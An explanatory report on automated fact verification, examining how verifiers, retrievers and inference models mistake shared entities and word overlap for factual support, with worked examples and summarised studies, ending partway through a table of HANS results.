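# Shared entities mistaken for factual support in automated fact verification

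## What it takes for a source to support a claim

Automated fact verification is the task of deciding automatically whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. It grew out of journalism, where a professional fact-checker can spend hours or days on a single claim. There are far more claims than fact-checkers, so researchers in natural language processing set out to automate parts of the job. The same kind of program now also checks the output of language models, for instance whether a summary agrees with its article or whether the page a chatbot cites contains what the chatbot attributes to it. A verifier is any model or program that takes a claim and a source and returns a verdict.

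A verifier can accept a false claim because the claim names the same people, companies, places or dates as the source, even though it states a different relation between them. For example, if an article reports that company A bought company B and the claim says that B bought A, the verifier may accept the claim because all the names match. How often this happens and how to detect it depend on what "support" means.

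### Support, entailment and truth

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, by Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, divides fact-checking into stages. Claim detection picks out statements worth checking. Evidence retrieval finds sources that bear on them. Claim verification compares each claim with the evidence and produces a verdict, ideally with a justification. An extra step often splits long texts into atomic claims, which are short statements of one fact each. The usual verdicts are supported, refuted and not enough information. These are the labels used in FEVER, the best-known dataset for the task, which is described in Thorne's *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims* (2022).

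In this invented example, the source is the sentence "In 2019 Halden Energy bought Norvik Wind from Brandt Capital." Three claims, each compared with that sentence, illustrate the labels.

- Claim A: "Brandt Capital sold Norvik Wind to Halden Energy."
- Claim B: "Norvik Wind bought Halden Energy from Brandt Capital."
- Claim C: "Halden Energy sued Norvik Wind and Brandt Capital."

The source supports claim A, which describes the same sale from the seller's side. Claim B is a role reversal, which keeps the entities and the verb but swaps who did what to whom. Claim C states a relation that is nowhere in the source.

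The relation between the source and claim A is called entailment. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of recognising it. A model reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. These outcomes correspond to the verification labels "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", so an NLI model can verify a claim when given the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis.

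A logician would require the hypothesis to be true in every possible situation in which the premise is true. Little in ordinary text meets that standard, so the field uses a looser one. Under the guidelines for NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), an evaluation by the US standards institute, the test is whether a reader can infer the meaning of one text from the other. By the usual definition, a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment*, reject that definition and ask instead whether the reader would be *justified* in the inference. Suppose that most people who skimmed the Halden sentence came away thinking that Norvik was the buyer. The text would then entail claim B by the usual definition, but not by Korman's, because the readers'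 inference was mistaken and unjustified. In this report, following Korman and colleagues, a source supports a claim if a reader of the source would be justified in concluding that the claim is true.

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test whether a source supports a claim by putting "According to the source" in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary hearer would affirm the result. Their example is a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968. The claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes the test because a reader can work out his age from the dates, even though the passage never mentions it. A source can therefore support a claim that a reader has to infer using arithmetic or common knowledge, such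 as the knowledge that when one company buys something from another, the second company has sold it.

Whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. If the newspaper got the Halden deal wrong, the source still supports claim A even though the claim is false. Claim C would be true if Halden did sue both companies in some later year, but the source would still not support it. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to other measures. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" for a similar reason, since many systems never assess the evidence itself.

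Claim B raises a smaller difficulty, because the source doesn't rule out a second deal, at some other time, in which Norvik bought Halden. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) faced the same problem in *Finding Contradictions in Text* with "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally". Both sentences could be true, but the paper counts them as a contradiction, on the ground that two sentences about the same event contradict each other if they are extremely unlikely to be true together. By that standard, the source refutes B but has too little information to settle C. A stricter standard might give B the same label as C. Under either standard, a verifier that labels B "supported" is wrong.

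### Counting entities and counting words

The cheapest way to compare a claim with a source is to count what they share. Entity overlap is the share of a claim's entities that also appear in the source:

entity overlap = |entities in both claim and source| / |entities in claim|

*Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Nan, Nallapati and colleagues, 2021) uses this ratio, which it calls precision-source, to score machine-written summaries. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) defines word overlap for NLI as the same fraction, with words in place of entities. Word order does not affect either ratio. The two ratios for the three Halden claims are as follows.

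| Claim | Does the source support it? | Entity overlap | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Brandt Capital sold Norvik Wind to Halden Energy | Yes | 3/3 | 6/8 |
| B: Norvik Wind bought Halden Energy from Brandt Capital | No | 3/3 | 8/8 |
| C: Halden Energy sued Norvik Wind and Brandt Capital | No | 3/3 | 6/8 |

Entity overlap does not distinguish the claims. Word overlap is worse because it ranks claim B, which reverses the roles, above claim A, which is true. Claim A scores lower because it paraphrases the source ("sold" and "to" are not in the source), while claim B reuses the source's words. Word overlap also does not separate A from C.

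There are six ways to put the three companies into the frame "X bought Y from Z". All six score 3/3 on entities and 8/8 on words, but the source supports only one. The Harrison passage has a similar problem. It contains both 25 and 29 as days of the month, the latter in his date of death, 29 November 2001. The false claim that he was 29 when the album came out therefore has the same word overlap as the true claim that he was 25.

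The notation of knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between entities, shows most clearly what entity counts discard. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues, 2026) represents a relation as a directed link from one entity to another, with a label and qualifiers such as time and place. The Halden sentence becomes a link from Halden Energy to Norvik Wind, with the label "bought" and the qualifiers "from Brandt Capital" and "in 2019". An entity count keeps the names but discards the link, its label and its direction.

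In practice, entity counts can be even looser. Nan and colleagues ignore dates and numbers because these come in too many formats to match reliably, so a claim that Halden bought Norvik in 2021 would get a full score. They also accept a match on part of a name. This sensibly lets "Obama" match "Barack Obama", but it would also count a non-existent "Halden Bank" as present in the source because "Halden" appears there.

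### Kinds of relational error

Entity overlap is good at catching invented entities. Nan and colleagues give the example of a summary that compares coffee drinking in Italy and the Netherlands with the UK, when the article never mentions the UK. They contrast this with summaries whose entities all appear in the article but are related in ways the article does not state, an error they call "much harder to identify" and leave to future work. Their remedy was to drop training sentences with unmatched entities. On XSum, a dataset of one-sentence news summaries, this raised the share of entities that appear in the source from 93.6% to 98.2%. That is a real improvement, but the score would not change if the summariser began to mix up the remaining entities.

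*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) provides the most useful classification of relational errors. FRANK is a benchmark of 2,250 machine-written news summaries in which human annotators marked the errors and sorted them by kind. To illustrate the kinds, suppose the Halden article continues: "Brandt Capital had owned Norvik Wind since 2011. After the sale it closed its Oslo office." Dates count as entities in the last column.

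| Kind of error | FRANK category | Example | Entity overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predicate | Relation error | Halden Energy leased Norvik Wind from Brandt Capital | 3/3 |
| Reversed roles | Entity error | Norvik Wind bought Halden Energy from Brandt Capital | 3/3 |
| Wrong time or place | Circumstance error | Halden Energy bought Norvik Wind in 2011 | 3/3 |
| Fact attached to the wrong entity | Entity error, or coreference error if a pronoun is to blame | Halden Energy closed its Oslo office | 2/2 |
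| Wrong link between events | Discourse link error | Brandt Capital sold Norvik Wind after closing its Oslo office | 3/3 |
| Invented entity, for contrast | Out of article error | Corvus Partners lent Halden Energy the money | 1/2 |

FRANK's categories do not fit this subject perfectly. "Entity error" covers both role reversals and simple substitutions of one entity for another, so its totals do not measure how common reversals are. "Out of article" covers any information missing from the source, whether or not it involves a new name, and claim C could arguably go there or under relation error. Even on sentences that all three annotators judged to be wrong, they agreed only moderately on the category (a kappa of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

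Still, automatic scores do behave differently on wrong relations than on unverifiable content. Pagnoni and colleagues tested BERTScore, which compares texts through numerical representations of their words. Its correlation with human judgement came mainly from unverifiable content, and it did poorly on errors of predicate, entity and circumstance.

### How often relations come out wrong

The harm done by a verifier that cannot detect mixed-up relations depends on how often language models mix them up. The best recent count comes from Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They gave nine open-weight models small sets of facts in the form "subject, predicate, object" and asked the models to express them in one or two sentences, in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian. Some of the facts were real, some altered and some fictional.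 Each model produced 11,388 outputs, and another language model, Kimi K3, labelled the errors in all of them.

Two of the labels are relevant here, one for a wrong relation between correct entities and one for a reversed relation. In one reversal, a small model received the fact that Ferdinand d'Este voices a character called Rákosníček and wrote that Rákosníček voices Ferdinand. The table shows the share of all outputs with each error, given as a range across inputs that the models treated as factual, fictional or counterfactual. It also includes figures from a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview.

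| Generating models | Wrong relation, Kimi | Wrong relation, DeepSeek | Reversed, Kimi | Reversed, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 100 billion parameters) | 0.7–1.3% | 0.6–1.5% | 0.4–0.8% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Medium | 1.5–2.2% | 1.6–2.7% | 1.3–1.8% | 1.8–3.1% |
| Small | 4.1–6.1% | 2.8–5.0% | 2.6–2.9% | 2.9–4.1% |

So relational errors are uncommon in the larger models, though at a 1% error rate, 200 such sentences would contain about two wrong relations. On these two labels, the judges differ by at most 1.5 percentage points for the same models and kind of input. They differ much more on unsupported additions. On inputs that the large models treated as counterfactual, Kimi found such additions in 0.7% of outputs and DeepSeek in 10.7%.

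These figures are machine estimates. Kochelka and colleagues checked the judges' overall scores against human annotation, but they warn that the error labels are less stable than the scores. The labels can also be too strict. In one case, calling a man a neurologist was labeled a "wrong relation" because the input gave neurology as his field. Leniency is more worrying, because the judges are themselves verifiers. If they tend to miss relational errors when the names match, the true error rates are higher than those in the table.

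People make such errors too, but perhaps not often. De Marneffe and colleagues collected 131 contradictions from news, Wikipedia and other existing texts, and only 3.1% of them came from sentence structure, the category that includes role reversals. The share was 16.3% in a dataset built to test inference, with pairs such as "Jacques Santer succeeded Jacques Delors" and "Delors succeeded Santer". Test sets can therefore make relational errors look more common than they are in ordinary text.

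### Two error rates

When errors are this rare, accuracy is a poor guide to a verifier. Imagine 1,000 generated sentences, 20 of which misstate a relation while the rest are fine. A verifier that accepts everything is right 98% of the time and catches nothing. Two separate rates avoid the problem:

false acceptance rate = unsupported claims accepted / all unsupported claims

false alarm rate = supported claims rejected / all supported claims

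Neither a verifier's false acceptance rate nor its false alarm rate means much without the other, particularly because many verifiers output a score, and whoever sets the cut-off can trade one kind of error for the other. For example, a verifier that accepts everything has a false acceptance rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of zero, and one that rejects everything has the reverse.

Papers rarely use these names. Many report a "false positive rate", which is the false acceptance rate if "positive" means that the source supports the claim, and the false alarm rate if "positive" means that the verifier has detected an error. Others give accuracy for each class, and subtracting each accuracy from 100% gives the two rates. Rajaee and colleagues, for example, tested a model based on BERT, an early pre-trained language model, on sentence pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs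 in the premise. The model was right on 99.7% of the entailed hypotheses and 13.3% of the rest, so its false alarm rate was 0.3% and its false acceptance rate was 86.7%.

Later sections give these two rates wherever the published numbers allow it. Precision, the share of a system's alarms that are correct, can be converted to these rates only if the paper also gives the number of claims of each kind. Recall on contradictions doesn't determine the rate of false acceptance, because a system that fails to label claim B a contradiction may have accepted it or may have answered that the source leaves the matter open, and only the first is a false acceptance.

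## Retrieval and scoring by shared entities

A verifier needs a source to compare with the claim. Sometimes the source comes with the task, as when a program checks a summary against its article. Otherwise a retriever has to find it, and most retrievers look for passages that share names and words with the claim, because a passage that never mentions Halden Energy is unlikely to show whether anyone bought it. The retrieved passages therefore already match the claim's entities, so checking for that match again adds very little.

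### Finding passages by name

FEVER's claims concern facts in Wikipedia, where a page's title is usually the name of its subject. According to *BEVERS* (2023), the first baseline ranked documents by TF-IDF, a score based on shared words that gives more weight to rare ones. Teams soon did better by searching for names. In the first FEVER competition, most systems extracted names, noun phrases and capitalised expressions from the claim, then used them as search terms or looked for them in Wikipedia's titles and articles, according to *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018). Claims usually contain a name; *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) counts an average of more than 1.5 named entities per claim in the FEVER test set, and as many as ten in some claims.

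The system in *UKP-Athene* (2018) uses entity linking, which matches a name in a text to the entry for the thing it names. It picks out possible names in the claim, searches all Wikipedia article titles for each one, and keeps the seven best matches. It then discards any article whose full title does not appear in the claim, ignoring word endings and anything in parentheses. Given the claim "Norvik Wind bought Halden Energy from Brandt Capital", such a system would fetch the three companies' pages, if they had them, and it would fetch the same pages if the claim said that Halden bought Norvik.

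Using names greatly improved evidence retrieval. In *Team Papelo* (2019), a plain TF-IDF search found the right evidence for 66.1% of claims, and adding each page's title to its sentences raised that to 68.3%. Fetching extra pages by name raised it to 80.8%, but a classifier then had to sort through an average of 128 candidate sentences per claim. Four years later, *BEVERS* still combined the two methods, matching names approximately against page titles and running separate TF-IDF searches over titles and full documents.

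Outside Wikipedia there may be no convenient titles, and retrievers rely more on words. A common choice is BM25, a refinement of TF-IDF. In the version that Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, use, the score of a passage is a sum over the words *t* in the claim:

score = Σ IDF(t) × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL))

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, *L* is the passage's length divided by the average length, and IDF(*t*) is larger for rarer words. The constants *k* and *b* control how much repetition and length matter. The sum doesn't depend on word order, so a true claim and its role reversal get the same passages with the same scores.

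More recent systems add dense retrieval, which turns the claim and each passage into a list of numbers (an embedding) and looks for passages whose numbers are close to the claim's. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) combine this with BM25 and reorder the results using a model that reads the claim and each passage together. They also try a retriever that follows relations. For the claim "The founder of Acme was born in France", it would go from Acme to its founder, Mira, then to her birthplace, and fetch the passages that state those links. On their small collections of evidence, this retriever returned the same passages as dense retrieval for all 293 test claims.

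A retriever should return sentences that mention a claim's entities but state a different relation between them, because such sentences can refute the claim. The best evidence against the claim that Norvik bought Halden is the sentence reporting that Halden bought Norvik, and a retriever that required the claimed relation would discard it. The error occurs when a verifier treats the shared entities as support.

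Claims and evidence can share names and still be very different texts. Usmanova and colleagues measured word overlap between claims and the evidence that annotators had chosen for them, using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two texts together. The averages were low:

| Dataset | Claims and evidence | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
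| Climate-FEVER | Climate claims, Wikipedia passages | 0.122 |
| AVeriTeC | Real-world claims, web evidence | 0.093 |
| SciFact | Expert-written claims, biomedical abstracts | 0.087 |
| ClimateCheck | Social media posts, scientific abstracts | 0.047 |

Jaccard similarity falls as the evidence gets longer, so these figures do not show that most of a claim's words are missing from the evidence. An eight-word claim whose words all appear in a passage of 80 different words scores only 0.10. Its word overlap as defined earlier, which divides by the claim's words alone, would be 100%. The low value for ClimateCheck probably does reflect a gap in vocabulary, since its posts use slang and hashtags that no abstract contains.

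### Why a match stops being informative

Bayes' rule gives the value of a match exactly. In terms of odds, it reads:

P(supported | overlap) / P(unsupported | overlap) = [P(supported) / P(unsupported)] × [P(overlap | supported) / P(overlap | unsupported)]

"Overlap" means that the passage names every entity in the claim. The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is how much overlap should multiply the odds that the claim is supported. The ratio is large, and overlap is good evidence, if overlap is much more common among supported claims than among unsupported ones, but if it is equally common in both, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

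In an invented example, the passage supports the claim in 100 of 10,000 claim-passage pairs. Of those 100 passages, 98 name all the claim's entities, and the other two use a pronoun or a different name. Of the remaining 9,900 passages, most are about something else, and only 99 name all the entities. The likelihood ratio of a match is therefore 98% divided by 1%, or 98, and a match raises the chance of support from 1% to about 50%.

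A retriever that selected passages by entity name would return all 197 pairs with a full match and seven near misses, two of which support their claims.

| Pairs | Passage supports claim | Passage does not | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100 | 9,900 | 1.0% |
| All pairs with a full match | 98 | 99 | 49.7% |
| Retrieved pairs | 100 | 104 | 49.0% |
| Retrieved pairs with a full match | 98 | 99 | 49.7% |

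Among the retrieved pairs, a full match occurs in 98% of the supported cases and 95% of the unsupported ones. The ratio is now 1.03, and a match raises the chance of support only from 49.0% to 49.7%. The second and fourth rows of the table are identical because they contain the same pairs. Retrieval has already used the match to select these pairs, so a verifier that also scores it counts the same evidence twice.

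Only two of the seven near misses (29%) support their claims, so a missing name is still a reason for suspicion. Entity checks therefore remain useful against invented names.

The same overlap in entities occurs without a retriever when a language model writes the claim from the source. The names in a summary mostly come from the article, whether or not the summary is accurate.

How close the ratio is to 1 depends on the retriever and the claims. Matching page titles ensures only that the page is about one of the claim's entities, so if a claim has three names, the presence of the other two on the page may still be informative. The calculation applies fully only when the retriever or the claim's writer has matched all the names.

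### Errors that remain when the evidence is there

Pavlíček and colleagues tried to measure how often a fact-checking system would still reach the wrong verdict if retrieval always succeeded. They followed each piece of evidence through the system for 293 claims from FEVER, its successor FEVER 2.0, which has claims written to fool such systems, and AVeriTeC. The judge was a small open-weight model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. In the first test, they made retrieval almost trivial by using stores of only 46 and 52 Wikipedia passages for the two FEVER datasets and supplying each AVeriTeC claim with the annotators' own questions and answers about it.

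The system made 62 errors on claims for which the store held evidence, and in 56 of them the judge had the complete evidence. In 33 of those 56 cases, the annotators had labelled the claim supported or refuted, but the system answered "not enough information". Most of these errors are therefore not evidence that verifiers accept whatever looks related.

The judge abstained in 15 of those 33 cases. For instance, given a passage describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction, it did not conclude that the film isn't horror. In the other 18, validation rules replaced the judge's verdict with an abstention. One rule started an extra check whenever a claim contained a reporting verb, and it treated the noun "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" as one. A system that equated shared names with support would not abstain in such cases.

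That leaves 23 wrong verdicts. Twelve came from the two Wikipedia datasets, where the only remaining possibility is that the system answered "supported" for a refuted claim or the reverse. The other 11 came from AVeriTeC, which has a fourth label for conflicting evidence. So at most 23 of the 56 errors were false acceptances, and the study did not test whether shared names caused any of them. In five cases, the judge reasoned correctly that a claim was refuted but wrote "supported" in the verdict field, and a rule prevented a false acceptance by changing the answer to an abstention. These slips have no obvious connection to entities either.

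The result also depends heavily on the evidence stores being tiny. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran the same claims against all of Wikipedia and large archives of web pages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. The system then made 90 errors on claims with evidence, only 20 of them when the judge had complete evidence. In 65 cases, some of the reference evidence was missing from the store or the search failed to find it. Even 20 is a generous figure, because for AVeriTeC the evidence now counted as complete if the judge saw some passage from each cited page.

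The most suggestive results on entity matching come from the 65 claims in the Wikipedia datasets that should have been judged "not enough information". For 39 of them, the small store held nothing on the claim's subject, and the system got one wrong. For the other 26, the store held sentences about a closely related claim, and the system got 15 wrong. With all of Wikipedia available, it got 51 of the 65 wrong, and 48 of those errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". Passages on the right subject seem to make the judge more likely to reach one of these verdicts. But this is fairly weak evidence about topical matching. Some of the verdicts may have been correct, because Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the judge had found evidence that the annotators overlooked. A wrong "refuted" is also not a false acceptance.

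Usmanova and colleagues call retrieval the main bottleneck. When they gave two Llama 3.1 models the annotators' evidence in place of retrieved documents, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points across the four datasets in the table above. This conflicts with Pavlíček's results less than it appears to, because retrieval had little opportunity to fail with his small stores and more with his large ones.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, shows the same pattern in the cross-benchmark study, on small samples of 63 and 55 claims:

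| What the model saw | Accuracy, AVeriTeC | Accuracy, ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Claim and retrieved evidence | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Claim and annotators' evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

With the right evidence, the model still disagreed with the label on 8 AVeriTeC claims and 16 ClimateCheck claims. Some of these may not be mistakes. Two Claude models reviewed 40 errors sampled from the study, and both judged the label wrong or debatable in 38% of them. The model also scores 81% without any evidence (first row), so its 87% with evidence may not be due to reading the evidence well.

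The results of both studies are consistent with entity matching, but neither study measures it. The errors in the cross-benchmark study are again mostly cautious. On the scientific and informal datasets, the language models usually erred by answering "not enough information" too often, when the retrieved passages were on topic but did not settle the claim.

### Counting how often two entities meet

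*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct measurement, using a system that relies on entity matching by design. The system decides when a language model should pause in the middle of an answer and look something up. Many earlier systems used the model's own confidence to decide this, but that confidence is often high when the model is wrong. QuCo-RAG instead checks the training data for signs that the facts in the answer have some basis.

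Before the model starts, the system checks how common the question's entities are in the training data, and it retrieves documents if they are rare. It then checks each sentence as the model writes it:

1. A small language model extracts the facts in the sentence as triplets, each with a head entity *h*, a relation *r* and a tail entity *t*.
2. The system counts the stretches of text in a training corpus that contain both *h* and *t*. The corpus has about 4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and each stretch is 1,000 tokens long.
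3. If the count is zero for any triplet, the system searches for the head entity and the relation, and the model rewrites the sentence using the results.

In one example, the model must name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. It correctly names the director, Xawery Żuławski, but says his mother is "Anna Żuławski". The two names never occur together in the corpus, so the system searches for "Xawery Żuławski mother" and finds the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

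The count does not include the relation. Min and colleagues deliberately left it out because a relation can be worded in many ways ("employed by", "worked at"), while names vary less. The order of the names doesn't matter. If the model had named Żuławski as the parent of Braunek, the count would have been the same as for the true sentence. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is asymmetric, because a count of zero is a strong warning but a positive count does not show that the relation is right.

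The method works well as a trigger for retrieval. Using models from the open OLMo 2 family, it raised the share of exactly correct answers by 5 to 12 points over the best competing method on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. To see what the count misses, Min and colleagues then had GPT-5.2-Thinking mark the hallucinated sentences in 200 wrong answers from each set.

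| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences | 183 | 202 |
| Caught by the co-occurrence count | 95 (51.9%) | 95 (47.0%) |
| Missed | 88 | 107 |
| Misses with a wrong relation | 60 (68.2%) | 63 (58.9%) |
| Caught after adding a relation check | 149 (81.4%) | 156 (77.2%) |
| Retrievals per question, without and with the relation check | 2.70, 3.74 | 2.43, 3.68 |

In the misses with a wrong relation, the two entities do appear together in the corpus, but the sentence misstates how they are connected. These misses make up about a third of all hallucinated sentences in each sample (60 of 183 and 63 of 202), which is direct evidence that matching entities lets many relational errors through.

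This number does not show how common such errors are in general, because the sample contained only wrong answers from one 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-5.2-Thinking decided what counted as a hallucination and what kind it was. If GPT-5.2-Thinking overlooked wrong relations between familiar names, the true number would be higher. The table also doesn't give the number of wrong relations that the count detected, so readers can't calculate a false acceptance rate for relational errors alone.

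When two entities do occur together, the relation check searches the corpus for the head, relation and tail as one exact phrase, and the system retrieves if there is no match. Detection rose by about 30 points with this check. But true sentences in unusual wording also fail it, and the false alarm rate is unknown because detection was tested only on hallucinations. The number of retrievals rose by 39% and 51%, which suggests a fair number of false alarms, though the share of exactly correct answers also rose by 2.4 and 2.1 points. The check seems to have some value, since retrieving more often does not guarantee such a gain. A rival method that searched after every sentence did much worse. Other relation checks compare meanings instead of exact strings.

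### Scores that measure resemblance

The oldest of these scores is entity overlap, which Nan and colleagues used for summaries. They reached 98.2% on XSum, which means almost every name matches in both good and bad summaries, so the likelihood ratio for a match must be close to 1.

Embeddings promise something better, because they are meant to capture the meaning of a whole text. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested how well they separate faithful answers from hallucinated ones. His detector averages three scores, each of which is higher when an answer looks less like its source:

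- the distance between the embedding of the answer and that of the closest document;
- the weakest entailment score that an inference model, the usual next stage in verification, gives to any sentence of the answer;
- the share of the answer's words with no close counterpart in the source.

Sinha sets the cut-off for the average by conformal prediction, a way of choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. He scores a few hundred known hallucinations and places the cut-off so that only about 5% of them score below it. With 629 hallucinations, the cut-off is the 32nd lowest score. The detector flags any new answer that scores at or above the cut-off, so it should catch about 95% of new hallucinations, provided they resemble the old ones. The guarantee does not cover faithful answers, so the detector must be judged by how many of those it also flags. Sinha calls this the false positive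 rate, which corresponds to the false alarm rate in this report.

| Dataset | Source of the false answers | Hallucinations caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Six language models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

Swapped answers are easy to catch because they belong to another question and don't fit the document. HaluEval's false answers stay on topic, and there the detector flagged every faithful answer. Hallucinations scored only slightly higher on average than faithful answers (0.332 against 0.302), and the cut-off had to be lowered to 0.060 to catch enough of the hallucinations. Every faithful answer scored above that cut-off, so the roughly 5% of hallucinations that the detector missed resembled their sources more closely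 than any faithful answer did. Word overlap likewise ranked the role reversal above the true paraphrase in the Halden claims.

For comparison, Sinha asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, whether each HaluEval answer was faithful to its document. It raised false alarms on only 7% of the faithful answers, but it also caught only 67% of the hallucinations (a false acceptance rate of 33%). Comparing it with the embedding detector is therefore unfair when that detector is set to catch 95%. With the cut-off relaxed to catch 67%, the embedding detector still had a false alarm rate of about 78%, so GPT-4o-mini is clearly better.

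Sinha concludes that similarity scores have a fundamental limit, but the evidence for that is a bit thin. The samples are small. About 92% of the 238 WikiBio texts contain hallucinations, so the 50% in that row rests on about 20 faithful texts at most. An ensemble of two inference models also did noticeably better than the rest on HaluEval, catching 93% of the hallucinations with a false alarm rate of 57%. The errors are not all relational, either. In a manual check of 30 HaluEval examples, Sinha found mostly subtle rewordings and plausible inferences, including misattributed claims and overgeneralisations. The results show that similarity scores can fail when a hallucination stays on topic, but not how much of that failure comes from shared entities.

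In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) train a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity during generation and estimates whether each token belongs to an invented entity. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the training labels by searching the web for each name, date and citation in thousands of answers. The probe needs no source text, so it assesses whether an entity is real and fits the facts, not whether a given text supports the claim.

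The best probes caught about 70% of hallucinated entities in long answers while wrongly flagging 10% of the genuine ones. Methods based on the model's uncertainty caught 27% to 39% at the same false alarm rate. The labels were imperfect. When Obeso and colleagues tested the labelling procedure by planting errors in Wikipedia passages, it found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

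They name relational errors as the approach's core limitation. If a sentence states a false relation between two real entities, "there is no single hallucinated entity to detect". The limitation is partial, because the labelling procedure sometimes marked a whole phrase as false when the error did not lie in any one name. The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, where there are no entities to invent, so they may respond to something broader than fabricated names.

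## Word overlap in natural language inference models

Once a verifier has a passage, it must decide whether the passage supports the claim. For years the usual tool has been an inference classifier, a pre-trained model such as BERT that developers fine-tune on labelled sentence pairs. The best-known training set is MNLI, a crowdsourced collection of about 393,000 pairs labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral. If a simple cue predicts the label well, the model may learn the cue instead of learning to work out who did what to whom.

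Natural language inference models can use word overlap as a shortcut for predicting entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, searched MNLI's training pairs for hypotheses made up entirely of words from the premise. They found 2,158 that the premise entails and 261 that it doesn't, so a model that always answered "entailment" on such pairs would be right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those with a second shortcut about negation, which leaves 128 pairs that neither shortcut handles.

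An ordinary test set won't reveal the problem, because it comes from the same source as the training data. If the exceptions are as rare in the test set as in the training set, at about 0.07% of examples, a model could fail on every one with no visible loss of accuracy.

Accuracy on MNLI also depends surprisingly little on word order. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, shuffled the words of each sentence, which makes "Halden bought Norvik" indistinguishable from "Norvik bought Halden". Four open-weight language models still kept 32% to 52% of their above-chance accuracy. A model that scores 89% on intact pairs, where chance is 33%, would score 61% if it kept half. On ANLI, whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, the same models kept at most 27%.

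Shared entities can't explain all of the four models' accuracy on MNLI. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun, which left almost no entities to match, the models kept 47% to 70% of their above-chance accuracy. They must also use other cues, such as negation words in the hypothesis, and fact-checking datasets contain similar cues.

### HANS and PAWS

McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS, on which the overlap shortcut is right exactly half the time. It targets three rules that a model might have learned:

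| Heuristic | Rule | False inference it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept |

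Each rule is a special case of the one above it. The first example reverses the roles, the second attaches a fact to the wrong entity, and the third asserts something that the premise mentions only as a condition.

The pairs in HANS come from templates. One subsequence template turns "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" into "The [noun 2] [verb]". Each heuristic has five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 pairs per template and 30,000 in all. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that go together in any combination, so that a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it sounds odd, as "The book read the student" would. Because the nouns are words like "doctor" and "actor" rather than names, HANS tests the effect of word overlap directly but provides only indirect evidence about matching named entities.

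They trained four models on MNLI and counted both "contradiction" and "neutral" as rejections. The table converts their accuracies into the two error rates.

| Model | How it reads a sentence | MNLI accuracy | False acceptance: lexical / subsequence / constituent | False alarm: same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | As an unordered set of words | 72% | 99% / 98% / 97% | 1% / 0% / 3% |
| ESIM | In sequence | 77% | 99% / 98% / 99% | 2% / 0% / 1% |
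| SPINN | Along a parse tree | 67% | 98% / 94% / 89% | 4% / 4% / 7% |
| BERT | All words at once, with their positions | 84% | 84% / 96% / 84% | 5% / 1% / 2% |

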